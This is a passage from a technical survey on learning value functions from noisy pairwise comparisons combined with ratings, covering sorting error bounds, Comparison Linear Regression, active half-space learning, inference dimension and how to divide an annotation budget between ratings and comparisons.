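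Braverman and Mossel (2009), in *Sorting from Noisy Information*, studied the ranking that agrees with as many of the comparisons as possible. If two items are r places apart in the true order, each of the r − 1 items between them should lose to the better one and beat the worse one, so their comparisons provide indirect evidence about the pair. The chance that most of this evidence is misleading falls exponentially with r, so nearly all the wrong pairs are only a few places apart. There are about n pairs at each of these distances, so the number of wrong pairs is of order n. They proved that, with high probability, the total displacement is of order n and no item is more than order log n places from its true position. Since there are about n²/2 pairs, ν is of order 1/n.

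Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) proved in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* that no algorithm can bring the expected total displacement of n items below order n when repeating a comparison always gives the same answer. The limit comes from neighbouring items. If every comparison has the same error rate, any third item is equally likely to beat either of two neighbours, so only the direct comparison distinguishes them, and it has a fixed chance of being wrong.

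An analyst who can choose each comparison based on earlier results needs only order n log n comparisons. For 1,000 items, n log₂ n is about 10,000, out of 499,500 possible pairs, though the actual number also depends on a constant that varies with λ. Mao and colleagues found that with N comparisons of random pairs, the best achievable number of wrong pairs is of order n³/(Nλ²), so reaching order n wrong pairs takes about n² comparisons. For 10,000 random comparisons of 1,000 items and λ = 0.3, the formula gives more wrong pairs than there are pairs, so it provides no useful guarantee.

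Xu and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by using the features. They train a model on random comparisons to score items, then rank the items by score. Each comparison therefore also provides information about similar items. In one simulation this ranking put 11.8% of the training pairs in the wrong order. The method still improved on ratings alone in most of the settings they tried.

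Computing time was once another obstacle. As Geissmann and colleagues point out, Braverman and Mossel's analysis gives a running time of n to a power of roughly 110,525/(1 − 2p)⁴, which is about 850,000 for an error rate p of 20%. The 2025 algorithm runs in time of order n log n and matches the older one's accuracy when all comparisons have the same error rate and that rate is below 25%. If the error rate can vary between pairs and can be zero for some, the guarantee holds only for rates below 1 in 11.

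Repeating comparisons can remove the remaining errors if each repeat is independent, for example when each comes from a different annotator and annotators' mistakes are unrelated. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, calculated how many comparisons are then needed for an exact ranking. At an error rate of 20%, their formula gives about 4.4 · n log₂ n comparisons, or 44,000 for 1,000 items.

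All these results depend on the errors being independent. If most annotators prefer longer answers regardless of quality, more comparisons will only make the ranking reflect that preference more reliably. Then ν does not fall towards zero as n grows, and the √ν of Theorem 3 applies again.

### The extra term and when it matters

Putting ν = 1/n into Theorem 3 gives an extra term of √(1/n) = n^(-1/2). Corollary 8 of Xu and colleagues therefore bounds the error under bounded comparison noise, apart from logarithmic factors, by

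m^(-2/3) + max{n^(-2s/d), n^(-1/2)}.

The resolution term n^(-2s/d) is the larger of the two when d is above 4s, and the two are equal at d = 4s. For a Lipschitz function with four or more features, noisy comparisons therefore give the same rate as a perfect ranking, because the resolution error is at least as large as the error from sorting mistakes. With one, two or three features, an error of 0.01 requires n = 10,000 ranked items under this bound, ten times as many as with a perfect ranking.

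Even this extra error is probably an artefact of the proof. Lemma 4 allows for the worst ranking with a given ν, in which many items move a long way across a jump in value. At ν = 1/n, the worst case has about √n misplaced items on each side of the jump, some of which move about √n places. Braverman and Mossel also showed that noisy sorting moves no item more than order log n places, so it does not produce such rankings, and only about log n items on each side can cross any given jump. Repeating the argument of Lemma 4 with this limit gives a bias of order (log n)/n instead of n^(-1/2). Since n is at least m, this is smaller than the rating term m^(-2/3) for large samples, whatever the number of features.

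### A simulation with noisy rankings

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of ranking errors on the previous section's simulated function, which has eight features. They used 100 ratings, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, and a ranking of 1,000 items. The true values had a standard deviation of 1. To make the ranking, they added separate noise to these values and sorted the results. They varied the standard deviation of this ranking noise from 0 to 5 and repeated the experiment 50 times.

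Ranking-Regression with a five-neighbour average in its last step beat ordinary five-neighbour prediction until the ranking noise reached about 1. The one-neighbour version beat ordinary one-neighbour prediction until the noise reached about 2.5. If the true values are roughly normally distributed, these noise levels reverse about 25% and 38% of the pairs. Without their constants, the formulas give a break-even point of 16%.

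The threshold is probably higher for one neighbour because ordinary one-neighbour prediction is a weaker baseline. It copies a single rating with all its noise, whereas averaging five ratings removes much of that noise without any ranking. Ranking-Regression also tolerated more ranking noise in a version with only 10 ratings, as expected when the alternative is worse.

The source of the mistakes in the ranking also matters. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues made the ranking by sorting noisy ratings of all 1,000 items, then gave the algorithm some of those ratings. They already matched the ranking's order, so isotonic regression had nothing to correct. The ranking still helped with unrated items, but this benefit disappeared once the algorithm had all 1,000 ratings. A similar loss could occur if one annotator makes the same mistakes in both the ratings and the comparisons.

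### Errors between nearly equal items

The bounded-noise assumption requires annotators to do clearly better than chance on every pair, including pairs of almost equal quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators correctly order two answers whose values differ by 0.01 only 50.25% of the time. As a ranking grows, the gaps between neighbouring items shrink towards zero, so no fixed λ is small enough for all of them.

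Such noise can put many pairs in the wrong order, but mistakes between nearly equal items have little effect on the estimated values. Suppose the true values of 1,000 answers are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and a ranking divides them correctly into ten blocks of 100 but reverses the order within every block. About 10% of pairs are wrong. The best non-decreasing fit gives each block its average value, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.003. In the earlier example with a jump from −1 to 1, a ranking with 1% of pairs wrong left an error of 0.14, more than forty times as much. The Kendall tau distance doesn't reflect this difference because it counts all wrong pairs equally.

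*Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies an extreme form of this noise. Comparisons are always right when two values differ by more than δ. When the values are closer, either result is possible, including the more damaging one. The threshold δ corresponds to what psychologists call the just noticeable difference. Comparing every pair once and sorting by the number of wins never misorders two items whose values differ by more than 2δ. If x exceeds y by more than 2δ, any item that y beats has a value at most δ above y's, which is more than δ below x's, so x beats it too. Since x also beats y, x has more wins.

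The value of the item in each place is therefore within 2δ of the value of the item that belongs there, so the bias from the wrong order is at most 4δ², however large ν is. Ajtai and colleagues also give an algorithm with the same guarantee that needs at most 4n^(3/2) comparisons. For 1,000 items, that is about 126,000 comparisons, instead of 499,500 to compare every pair. The model underestimates errors on large gaps, because real annotators occasionally misjudge even very different items, and overestimates errors on small gaps.

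An analyst also has little reason to collect enough comparisons to order near-ties correctly. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019) shows that the minimum number of comparisons needed for an exact ranking depends on the gaps between items. Detecting a preference that departs from 50% by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² comparisons. For the two answers whose values differ by 0.01, Δ is about 0.0025, so ordering them takes about 160,000 comparisons, while confusing them would change a squared error by at most 0.0001.

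A realistic model would let accuracy rise gradually with the gap and limit how many pairs can be near-ties. Xu and colleagues mention a condition of this kind, known in classification as Tsybakov noise, but they knew of no efficient algorithm for combining such comparisons into a complete ranking.

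## Linear functions and classifiers: what comparisons settle and what ratings must add

An analyst who knows that the function is linear can learn from comparisons without building a ranking. A linear function

f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

has only d unknown weights, and every comparison restricts them directly. The number of comparisons therefore has to grow only roughly in proportion to d, not exponentially as for a general function. The ratings have to fix just one number.

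### Comparisons as classification examples

An item x has a higher value than an item z exactly when w·(x − z) is positive, so a comparison is an example in a classification problem. Its features are the differences between the two items' features, and its label is the winner. The task is to find weights that give the weighted sum the right sign. Such classifiers are called *half-spaces* because the boundary where the weighted sum is zero cuts the feature space in two.

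The weights have a length r = ‖w‖ and a direction v = w/r. Only the direction affects the sign of the weighted sum. Suppose the value of an answer is 3 times its accuracy plus 4 times its clarity, so that w = (3, 4), r = 5 and v = (0.6, 0.8). An analyst who doesn't know the weights could learn about them from three comparisons:

| First answer (accuracy, clarity) | Second answer | Difference | Winner | Implication |
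|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, −1) | Second | w₂ > w₁ |
| (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, −2) | First | w₂ < 1.5w₁ |
| (0, 4) | (5, 0) | (−5, 4) | First | w₂ > 1.25w₁ |

The weight on clarity must be between 1.25 and 1.5 times the weight on accuracy, which leaves a range of 5 degrees for the direction. More comparisons would narrow it towards the true ratio of 4/3. But the weights (30, 40) and (0.3, 0.4) give the same winner as the true weights in every comparison. An answer with features (1, 1) has a value of 7 under the true weights, 70 under the larger ones and 0.7 under the smaller ones, so even a rough rating of it would show which length is right.

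A constant term b in f(x) = w·x + b would also cancel in the difference. Xu and colleagues assume there is no such term. If there were, the ratings would have to determine two numbers instead of one.

### Comparison Linear Regression

*Comparison Linear Regression* (CLR) estimates the direction from comparisons and the length from ratings. Xu and colleagues analyse it alongside Ranking-Regression, and the linear case also has a conference paper of its own, *Interactive Linear Regression with Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2018). The algorithm has four steps:

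1. Pair up items, ask which item in each pair has the higher value, and record the difference in features together with the winner.
2. Train a linear classifier on these n examples and rescale its weights to length 1. The result, v̂, is the estimated direction.
3. Ask for ratings y₁, …, y_m of m randomly chosen items X₁, …, X_m.
4. Estimate the length as

r̂ = Σ (v̂·X_i) y_i / Σ (v̂·X_i)²,

and predict the value r̂(v̂·x) for a new item x.

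The formula in step 4 is ordinary least squares with a single feature, v̂·X. In the example, suppose the classifier has found the right direction and an annotator rates three answers, with features measured from their averages so that they can be negative:

| Answer (accuracy, clarity) | v̂·X | True value | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | 7 | 8 |
| (2, −1) | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | −1.4 | −7 | −7 |

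The numerator is 11.2 + 0.4 + 9.8 = 21.4 and the denominator is 4.08, so r̂ is about 5.2. The estimated weights are (3.1, 4.2), close to the true (3, 4). The calculation would look the same with d features, because step 4 uses only the combined feature v̂·X.

### How ratings and comparisons affect the error

Suppose the features have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The mean squared error is then the squared distance between the estimated and the true weights, and it has roughly two parts:

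error ≈ σ²/m + r²‖v̂ − v‖².

The first part comes from uncertainty about the length. It is the usual d/m error of linear regression, but with one feature instead of d, which makes it 1/m. The second part comes from error in the estimated direction, and more ratings do not reduce it.

Theorem 9 of Xu and colleagues makes this precise. Write ε for the classifier's guaranteed error rate on new pairs, and let ν be the probability that a comparison of a random pair is wrong. The error is then at most of order

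1/m + log²m · ε + ν²,

apart from factors that grow even more slowly than logarithms. The proof actually supports a stronger bound, with ε² in place of ε. For normally distributed features, two directions at an angle of θ radians disagree on a share θ/π of random pairs. The angle is therefore proportional to the classifier's error rate, and the error in the predicted values is proportional to the square of the angle. A v̂ that orders 1% of pairs wrongly is about 0.031 radians from the true direction, which adds only 0.001r² to the error.

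Corollary 10 covers random comparisons without errors. A linear classifier that agrees with n such examples misclassifies a share of about d/n of new ones, so CLR has the rate

1/m + d/n,

again without logarithms. With ε² the second term becomes (d/n)², which is smaller whenever n is above d.

No number of comparisons can reduce the 1/m term. Theorem 11 proves this with two functions that depend only on the first feature, one with a weight close to zero and the other with a weight of 1/√m. Both put all items in the same order, so comparisons cannot distinguish them. With 100 ratings, the two weights are about 0 and 0.1, and the noise in an estimated weight is also about 0.1. An error of order 1/m therefore remains for any method, including one that chooses which items to rate.

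### Random and chosen comparisons

Random comparisons become less useful as the estimate improves. In the two-feature example, once comparisons have narrowed the direction of v to a range of 5 degrees, a new pair can narrow it further only if its difference is almost perpendicular to v. The winner of any other pair is already known. If the features are normally distributed, only about 1 random pair in 36 can narrow the range.

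An *active* learner avoids this waste by choosing pairs that its current estimate considers nearly tied. Each round of about d such comparisons reduces the remaining angle by a constant factor. The classifier's error rate then falls exponentially, and CLR has the rate

1/m + exp(−n/d),

with a constant in the exponent. Finding the near-ties takes a large pool of items and some computing, but no extra work from annotators, because a program can find them from the features alone.

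Choosing which items to rate helps much less. Xu and colleagues cite a result that it reduces the error of linear regression by at most a constant factor, and not at all when the features have a spherical normal distribution.

For d = 1,000 features, rating noise of variance 1, weights of length 1 and a target error of 0.01, the formulas give the following numbers, ignoring constants and logarithms:

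| Method | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 100,000 | 0 |
| CLR, random comparisons | 100 | 10,000 |
| CLR, chosen comparisons | 100 | 2,300 |

The last column uses ε². The weaker bound in the theorem would require 100,000 random comparisons or 4,600 chosen ones. Either way, 100 ratings are enough, regardless of the number of features.

Comparisons cannot reduce the total amount of data much further. Theorem 22 shows that with n comparisons, m ratings and d features, the error stays above a fixed constant for some linear function if 2n + m is less than d. This is because the comparisons and ratings involve at most 2n + m items and reveal no more than the exact values of those items would, and fewer than d exact values always leave a whole line of possible weights. With 1,000 features and 100 ratings, a method needs at least 450 comparisons, so the 2,300 in the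 table are about five times this lower bound.

The table favours comparisons because it assumes they are error-free but that the noise in a rating is as large as the spread of the true values. Active learning also concentrates on near-ties, which people are most likely to get wrong. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues predicted people's ages from 128 features of their photographs, using 4,063 comparisons. Choosing the pairs actively helped only slightly. They explain that there were enough comparisons for the method to converge with or without active selection, which is consistent with the formula, since (128/4,063)² is only 0.001.

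For a reward model with 4,096 fixed features and a linear final layer, the same formulas give about 410,000 ratings if only ratings are used, or 100 ratings plus either 41,000 random comparisons or 9,400 chosen ones. These figures assume that the features meet the theory's conditions, which is not guaranteed.

### The distribution of the features

CLR's guarantee requires *isotropic log-concave* features. Isotropic features have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. An analyst can usually arrange this by rescaling, since unrated items are enough to estimate means and correlations. Log-concave means that the logarithm of the density is a concave function, as it is for normal distributions and for uniform distributions on convex sets. Rescaling cannot make a distribution log-concave if it isn't already, for example if it has several separate clusters.

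The guarantee needs this condition because a classifier can order every pair correctly and still have the wrong direction. Suppose an answer has two yes-or-no features, whether it cites a source and whether it is polite. With weights of 3 and 1, an answer with both features ranks highest, followed by one with only a source, one that is only polite, and one with neither. Weights of 3 and 2 give the same order, so no comparison can distinguish the two sets of weights, although their predictions differ by one point for every polite answer. When the features have a log-concave distribution, directions that are far apart must order a substantial share of pairs differently.

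The assumption also makes the computation manageable when comparisons contain errors. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) describes efficient algorithms for half-spaces with a margin (a gap between the boundary and the examples). Their misclassification rate is at most η + ε, where η is the highest label error rate on any example. If annotators are wrong 30% of the time on a few hard pairs and almost never on the others, a classifier could meet this guarantee while misordering nearly 30% of all pairs, which would make it useless for finding a direction.

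### Systematic and independent errors

The ν² term in Theorem 9 allows comparison errors to follow any pattern. Suppose annotators consistently overweight clarity, choosing as if the weights were (3, 5) instead of (3, 4). The two directions are 5.9 degrees apart, so with normally distributed features about 3.3% of comparisons are wrong. More comparisons bring v̂ closer to the wrong direction. Since the true weight vector has length 5, the remaining error is about 0.27, or 1% of the variance of the true values.

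This is much milder than the √ν in the bound for Ranking-Regression, because an annotator's mistakes cannot distort a linear function in one place without changing it everywhere. The linear bound requires a classifier that can tolerate such mistakes, and the efficient active method that Xu and colleagues use tolerates them only when ν is at most of the order of the target error rate ε.

Ratings can also correct a biased direction if the algorithm uses them to estimate more than the length. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues change step 4 to a linear regression on all d original features plus v̂·x. With few ratings, the fit can rely mostly on v̂·x, and with many, it can adjust the weights on the individual features. They report that this predicts better than estimating the length alone.

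Bounded comparison noise, with margin λ over chance, does less harm because enough comparisons can average out independent errors. The difficulty in 2018 was computational. One known method needed few comparisons but an impractical amount of computing. The best efficient active method, published by Awasthi and co-authors in 2016, needed on the order of d to the power 1/(2λ)⁴ comparisons, with a further constant in the exponent. Xu and colleagues left the large gap between the two methods as an open problem.

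Later work on half-spaces has largely closed it. Zhang, Shen and Awasthi (2020), in *Efficient active learning of sparse halfspaces with arbitrary bounded noise*, gave the first efficient active method whose label requirement is polynomial in 1/λ. Zhang and Li (2021), in *Improved Algorithms for Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Massart and Tsybakov noise*, then reduced the requirement to nearly the theoretical minimum. For d = 1,000, without constants or logarithms, the progress looks like this:

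| Efficient active method | Comparisons | 20% wrong (λ = 0.3) | 45% wrong (λ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and co-authors, 2016 | d^(1/(2λ)⁴) | 10^23 | 10^30,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | d/(2λ)⁴ | 7,700 | 10,000,000 |
| Zhang and Li, 2021 | d/(2λ)² | 2,800 | 100,000 |

Both newer methods first find a rough direction, then improve it in rounds. In each round they request labels only for examples in a narrow band around the current boundary, and they narrow the band as the estimate improves. The classical perceptron algorithm adjusts its weights only when its prediction disagrees with the label. Zhang and colleagues found that this rule can fail under bounded noise, and added a smaller adjustment when the prediction and the label agree, with a size that depends on the noise level. Zhang and Li's rule doesn't require knowing the noise level.

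These results are about half-spaces, but they also apply to step 2 of CLR. The difference of two independent log-concave items is log-concave. The error rate may depend on both items and not only on their difference, but its average over pairs with the same difference still stays below the limit. Random comparisons also work, since *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) gives a polynomial-time method that learns from random examples for a broad class of distributions, including log-concave ones.

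Comparisons also lead to the easier version of this problem. Swapping the two items reverses both the difference between their features and the result, so the boundary always passes through the origin. According to *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026), such half-spaces take polynomial time to learn when the noise is bounded and the features are normally distributed. If the boundary may lie anywhere, the complexity is of order d^(log(1/ε)), which grows faster than any polynomial.

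Near-ties remain a problem, because no fixed λ covers them under the Bradley–Terry model. Zhang and Li also study this kind of noise, with a parameter α that is 1 for bounded noise and smaller when near-ties are harder. Their general bound is

d · (1/ε)^((2−2α)/(2α−1)),

which requires α above 1/2. Under Bradley–Terry, an annotator's advantage over chance shrinks in proportion to the difference in value. This corresponds to α = 1/2, exactly where the bound becomes infinite. Even above that point, their method has a better guarantee than learning from random examples only when α exceeds about 0.72. The exponential advantage of active comparisons therefore depends on annotators doing clearly better than chance on pairs that are almost equal.

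### Yes-or-no labels and the search for a threshold

A company may only want to know whether an answer is acceptable. An annotator then gives a yes-or-no label instead of a rating, and an answer is acceptable if its underlying score is above some threshold. Adding 5 to every score changes no comparison, but it can change which answers are above the threshold. Comparisons can therefore rank the answers but can't determine which ones are acceptable.

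Labels are needed only to locate the point in the ranking where answers change from one class to the other. Given a perfect ranking of 1,000 answers and error-free labels, an analyst can get a label for the middle answer, discard the half whose labels are now known, and repeat with the rest. This takes about ten labels, regardless of the number of features.

*Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) extends this binary search to noisy labels and comparisons. The procedure sorts a set of items with Quicksort, divides the sorted list into groups, and starts with the middle group. It requests labels for a few random items there and takes a majority vote. If most are acceptable, the threshold is in that group or below it, and otherwise it is above. Once the search has found the boundary group, the procedure labels every item above it acceptable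 and every item below it unacceptable. An ordinary active learning algorithm then trains on these inferred labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 answers in 20 groups of 50, and each label is wrong 20% of the time. If a group lies entirely on one side of the threshold, a majority vote of 15 labels is wrong about 0.4% of the time. The search takes about five votes, or 75 labels. A wrong vote in the group that contains the threshold matters little, because it moves the boundary by at most about one group.

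The requirements for half-spaces depend on how reliable the labels are near the threshold, which is described by κ. A value of κ = 1 means bounded label noise, and larger values mean that labels near the threshold are closer to coin flips. All entries omit logarithms.

| Label noise | Labels without comparisons | Labels with comparisons | Labels and comparisons together | Tolerable comparison error |
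|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (κ = 1) | d | A number independent of d | d | ε² |
| Harder near the threshold (κ > 1) | d(1/ε)^(2κ−2) | (1/ε)^(2κ−2) | (1/ε)^(2κ−2) + d | ε^(2κ) |

With κ = 2, 1,000 features and a target of 10% misclassified items, learning from labels alone would require 100,000 labels. With comparisons, about 100 labels and 1,000 comparisons are enough, because the total adds the effects of the number of features and the difficulty of the labels instead of multiplying them. Lower bounds in the same paper show that the label and comparison requirements are both optimal up to logarithmic factors. The efficient version of the method assumes isotropic log-concave features, as CLR does.

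The last column is the main obstacle. For κ = 2 and a target of 10%, no more than about 1 comparison in 10,000 may be wrong, and the limit is stricter if the procedure must rarely fail. For bounded label noise, the limit is about 1 in 100. However, a wrong comparison between two acceptable answers does no harm, since both belong on the same side of the threshold.

That limit has the same cause as the √ν in the bound for Ranking-Regression. In the previous section's example, with 1% of pairs in the wrong order, at least 71 of the 1,000 answers fall on the wrong side of any threshold. Xu, Zhang and colleagues prove that a comparison error of ν′ can force a misclassification rate of √ν′ when labels serve only to place a threshold. An analyst with more labels could also use them to correct the order.

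CLR uses a simpler idea, treating each comparison as a label for the difference of two items. According to the same paper, this does not work well in its setting without a further assumption about the noise. The paper's conditions do not limit mistakes between two answers on the same side of the threshold, but CLR learns from those comparisons too. Sorting is safer if annotators reliably prefer acceptable answers to unacceptable ones but order two good answers by some other standard.

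### Inference dimension

The procedure above saves labels but still needs about d comparisons. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, set the stricter goal of finding the labels of all n items in a pool without mistakes, using a number of labels and comparisons that grows only with log n. They assume that every answer from the annotator is correct.

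In an example with two features, a straight line separates acceptable from unacceptable items. In each round, the algorithm draws 30 random items and asks for all their labels. It then uses at most 30 comparisons to find the acceptable item q closest to the line and the closest unacceptable one. Let p and r be the corners next to q on the convex hull of the sampled acceptable items, the smallest convex shape that contains them. Both score at least as high as q, so moving from q towards either of them never lowers the score. Every item in the cone that starts at q and opens between p and r is therefore acceptable. The same argument works on the other side of the line. With probability at least 1/2, a round determines the labels of half of the remaining items, so the expected number of rounds for n items is of order log n. Without comparisons, the worst case requires a label for every item.

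*Inference dimension* generalises this argument. It is the smallest number k such that, among any k items, at least one has a label that follows from the labels and comparisons of the others. For a threshold on a line, k is 3. If all three items have the same label, the middle one's label follows from the other two. Otherwise, the middle item shares its label with one neighbour, whose label then follows from the other two. For straight lines in the plane, k is 5. An algorithm can find all n labels using on the order of k log k · log n questions. If k is infinite, some distributions require on the order of 1/ε questions for an error rate of ε, so comparisons no longer give an exponential saving.

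With three or more features, the inference dimension of half-spaces is infinite. Kane and colleagues construct n items for which every comparison has the same result whether none or exactly one is acceptable. Only a label can reveal the acceptable item, so the annotator may have to label nearly all n items.

Two conditions exclude such cases:

- If the description of each item takes at most B bits, about B · log n questions are enough, apart from smaller logarithmic factors.
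- If every item lies at least γ from the boundary and at most ρ from the origin, about d · log(ρ/γ) · log n are enough.

N yes-or-no features give 2^N possible items, and the first condition gives a bound of order N² log²N questions. With 20 features, that is roughly 7,500 questions for about a million items, ignoring the constant. It is an open question whether an algorithm can also do the computation in polynomial time.

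### Reliable classification with noisy answers

If an annotator mislabels q, the algorithm may infer the wrong label for every item in the cone. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, make the method tolerate bounded noise in both labels and comparisons, even when repeating a question always gives the same answer.

The algorithm begins with the noisy sorting method of Braverman and Mossel, which places every item close to its true position. Items far enough apart in the sorted list are therefore almost certainly in the right order. The algorithm selects a small set of such items, corrects their labels using their neighbours, and infers as many other labels as it can by linear programming. It then repeats the process on the remaining items.

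The resulting classifier may reply "don't know" for a share ε of items, but with high probability it makes no errors at all on the rest. For half-spaces the number of questions is of order

(d/λ¹⁰) · log³(1/ε),

apart from smaller logarithmic factors and the dependence on the allowed chance of failure. The features may have *s-concave* distributions, a broader family than log-concave ones that includes some with heavy tails. The boundary need not pass through the origin. This matters when few items are acceptable, because random labels may take a long time to find even one, whereas comparisons lead towards the highest-scoring items.

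Labels alone cannot provide the same reliability. Hopkins and colleagues show that for items on a circle, no finite number of labels is enough, even if the classifier may reply "don't know" for half the items. With d features and a margin, some distributions require at least 2^(d−1) labels but only a polynomial number of questions when comparisons are available.

The method is still far from practical. If 20% of answers are wrong, so that λ = 0.3, the factor 1/λ¹⁰ is about 170,000, and the running time is a polynomial whose exponent grows like 1/λ⁵, which is about 400. When answers become nearly random close to the boundary or between nearly tied items, their bounds on the number of questions grow as a power of 1/ε instead of a power of log(1/ε). They also prove that a power of 1/ε is unavoidable for this kind of noise, so the main benefit of comparisons in that case is reliability.

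## Dividing a budget between ratings and comparisons

An analyst with a fixed budget can spend it on ratings, on comparisons or on both. Xu and colleagues price a comparison at 1 and a rating at c, the *cost ratio*, and minimise the error subject to a total budget C. For CLR, the n in the error bound is the number of comparisons, so the constraint is cm + n ≤ C. For Ranking-Regression, n is the number of ranked items, and ranking them takes about n log₂ n comparisons. The constraint is then

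cm + n log₂ n ≤ C.

### A worked example with four features

This example uses a Lipschitz function of four features, a budget of 10,000 and a cost ratio of 10. If every constant and logarithmic factor in the error equals 1, the error is m^(-1/3) with ratings alone and m^(-2/3) + n^(-1/2) with Ranking-Regression.

Spending the whole budget on ratings buys 1,000 of them and gives an error of 0.100. The best mixture has an error of 0.058, the sum of a rating term of 0.018 and a resolution term of 0.040. It uses about 425 ratings, which cost 4,250, and 620 ranked items, which require 620 × 9.28, or about 5,750, comparisons. If we mistakenly counted each comparison as a ranked item, the error would appear to be only 0.031.

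The exact split matters little, since any number of ratings from 300 to 525 keeps the error below 0.060. The cost ratio matters much more, as the same calculation shows for other values of c. Each mixture includes at most one rating per ranked item, as the theory assumes.

| Cost ratio (c) | Ratings alone | Error | Ratings in the best mixture | Ranked items | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.046 | 920 | 920 | 0.043 |
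| 2 | 5,000 | 0.058 | 850 | 850 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.100 | 425 | 620 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.215 | 65 | 400 | 0.112 |

When a rating costs no more than a comparison, the gain almost disappears. The errors before rounding are 0.0435 and 0.0464, and rating some items more than once would lower the first to about 0.041.

The number of features also matters, and more features do not always favour the mixture. For c = 10 and the same budget:

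| Features (d) | Error, ratings alone | Error, best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 0.178 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.289 |

With one feature, the money spent on ranking would be better spent on ratings. With ten, the budget pays for a ranking of about 780 items, far too few to cover a ten-dimensional cube, and nearly all of the remaining error is resolution error. A budget a hundred times larger would widen the gap between the two methods, with errors of about 0.147 for ratings alone and 0.114 for the mixture. Ranking-Regression has a better rate in high dimensions, but an analyst needs a large budget to benefit much from it.

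These figures depend heavily on the constants that the calculation ignores. The logarithmic factors in the proven bound multiply to about 250 for 425 ratings and 620 ranked items, so the example assumes that they come from slack in the proof. The number of comparisons needed for sorting matters just as much. When 20% of comparisons are wrong, an exact ranking takes about 4.4 · n log₂ n comparisons by the formula in the section on comparison errors. At that rate, with c = 10 and four features, the budget covers about 225 items, all of them rated, and the error is 0.094 instead of 0.058. An approximate ranking should take fewer comparisons. If the analyst compared every pair, the budget would cover only about 130 items, and the error would be 0.126, which is higher than with ratings alone.

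### The break-even point for a linear function

For CLR with random, error-free comparisons, the error is about 1/m + d/n, again with constants and logarithms set to 1. Minimising this subject to cm + n = C gives

error = (√c + √d)² / C,

whereas ratings alone give cd/C. The mixture is better when √c + √d is less than √(cd), or equivalently when

1/√c + 1/√d < 1.

With 50 features, CLR has an advantage only if a rating costs more than about 1.4 times as much as a comparison. With four features, the ratio must exceed 4, because there are few weights to learn and ratings can determine them directly. As the number of features d grows, the break-even ratio approaches 1, so CLR, unlike Ranking-Regression, keeps its advantage in high dimensions.

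### Simulations at different cost ratios

Xu and colleagues simulated both methods with explicit prices. For Ranking-Regression, they used their eight-feature function and a budget of 500c, exactly enough for 500 ratings. They bought 50, 100 or 200 ratings and spent the rest on comparisons of random pairs.

At c = 2, for example, 100 ratings leave 800 comparisons, which alone cannot sort 1,000 items. Xu and colleagues therefore used the learned ranker, a support vector machine with error rates of 11.8% on training pairs and 13.8% on validation pairs.

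With error-free comparisons, Ranking-Regression beat five-nearest-neighbour prediction from ratings alone for almost every cost ratio and number of ratings. It also won in most cases when c was fixed at 5 and the budget varied from 500 to 4,000. Another experiment added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as in the ratings, to each value before comparing. This makes about 15% of comparisons wrong if the true values are roughly normal. The gains were smaller but remained for cost ratios of 2 or more.

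These results are better than the worked example suggests because the learned ranker, unlike a sorting algorithm, shares information between similar items. How well it does so depends on the model. Xu and colleagues also scored each item by the average number of comparisons won by its 25 nearest neighbours. At c = 10, this still beat ratings alone, but by less than the support vector machine did. The baseline was again nearest neighbours, so the earlier caveat about stronger methods still applies.

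The CLR experiments used 50 features and 50 weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. With a budget of 50c, CLR beat two standard linear regression methods, the lasso and linear support vector regression, only when the cost ratio was above about 5 for random comparisons or about 3 for chosen ones. At a fixed ratio of 5, chosen comparisons helped at most budgets, while random comparisons helped only when the budget would buy fewer than about 250 ratings.

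The break-even ratios are higher than the 1.4 from the formula, probably because the simulated ratings were very accurate. Weights drawn this way give true values a standard deviation of about 7, compared with 0.5 for the rating noise. Fifty exact ratings would normally determine all 50 weights, so it is hard for comparisons to do better than nearly exact ratings. Comparisons are more useful when ratings are noisy.

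### When comparisons cost more than ratings

The cost ratio can also be close to or below 1. Workers who judged rental prices for Xu and colleagues took about a minute for either a rating or a comparison, and *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that comparisons were not significantly faster than ratings. Reading two long answers can easily take longer than reading one. Combining ratings and comparisons can still help in this case if the goal is to find the best items in a fixed list rather than to estimate a function.

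Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score they estimate along with the others. They simulated 100 items, with pairs chosen at random and ratings costing the same as comparisons. Spending the whole budget on comparisons did slightly better than spending it on ratings or an equal mixture, but the differences were very small.

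Combining ratings and comparisons did better than using either alone after they changed the task in three ways. They drew the true scores from a distribution with a few extreme values and gave errors on high-scoring items exponentially more weight. They also collected the ratings first and used them to choose pairs, so that items with high estimated scores appeared more often. A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating. In the largest experiment, which also grouped the items into five known clusters, a weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either kind of judgement alone to over 0.9 with both. Spending anywhere from 10% to 90% of the budget on comparisons gave nearly the same result. That budget was enough for 1,000 ratings of every item, far more than most projects could collect.

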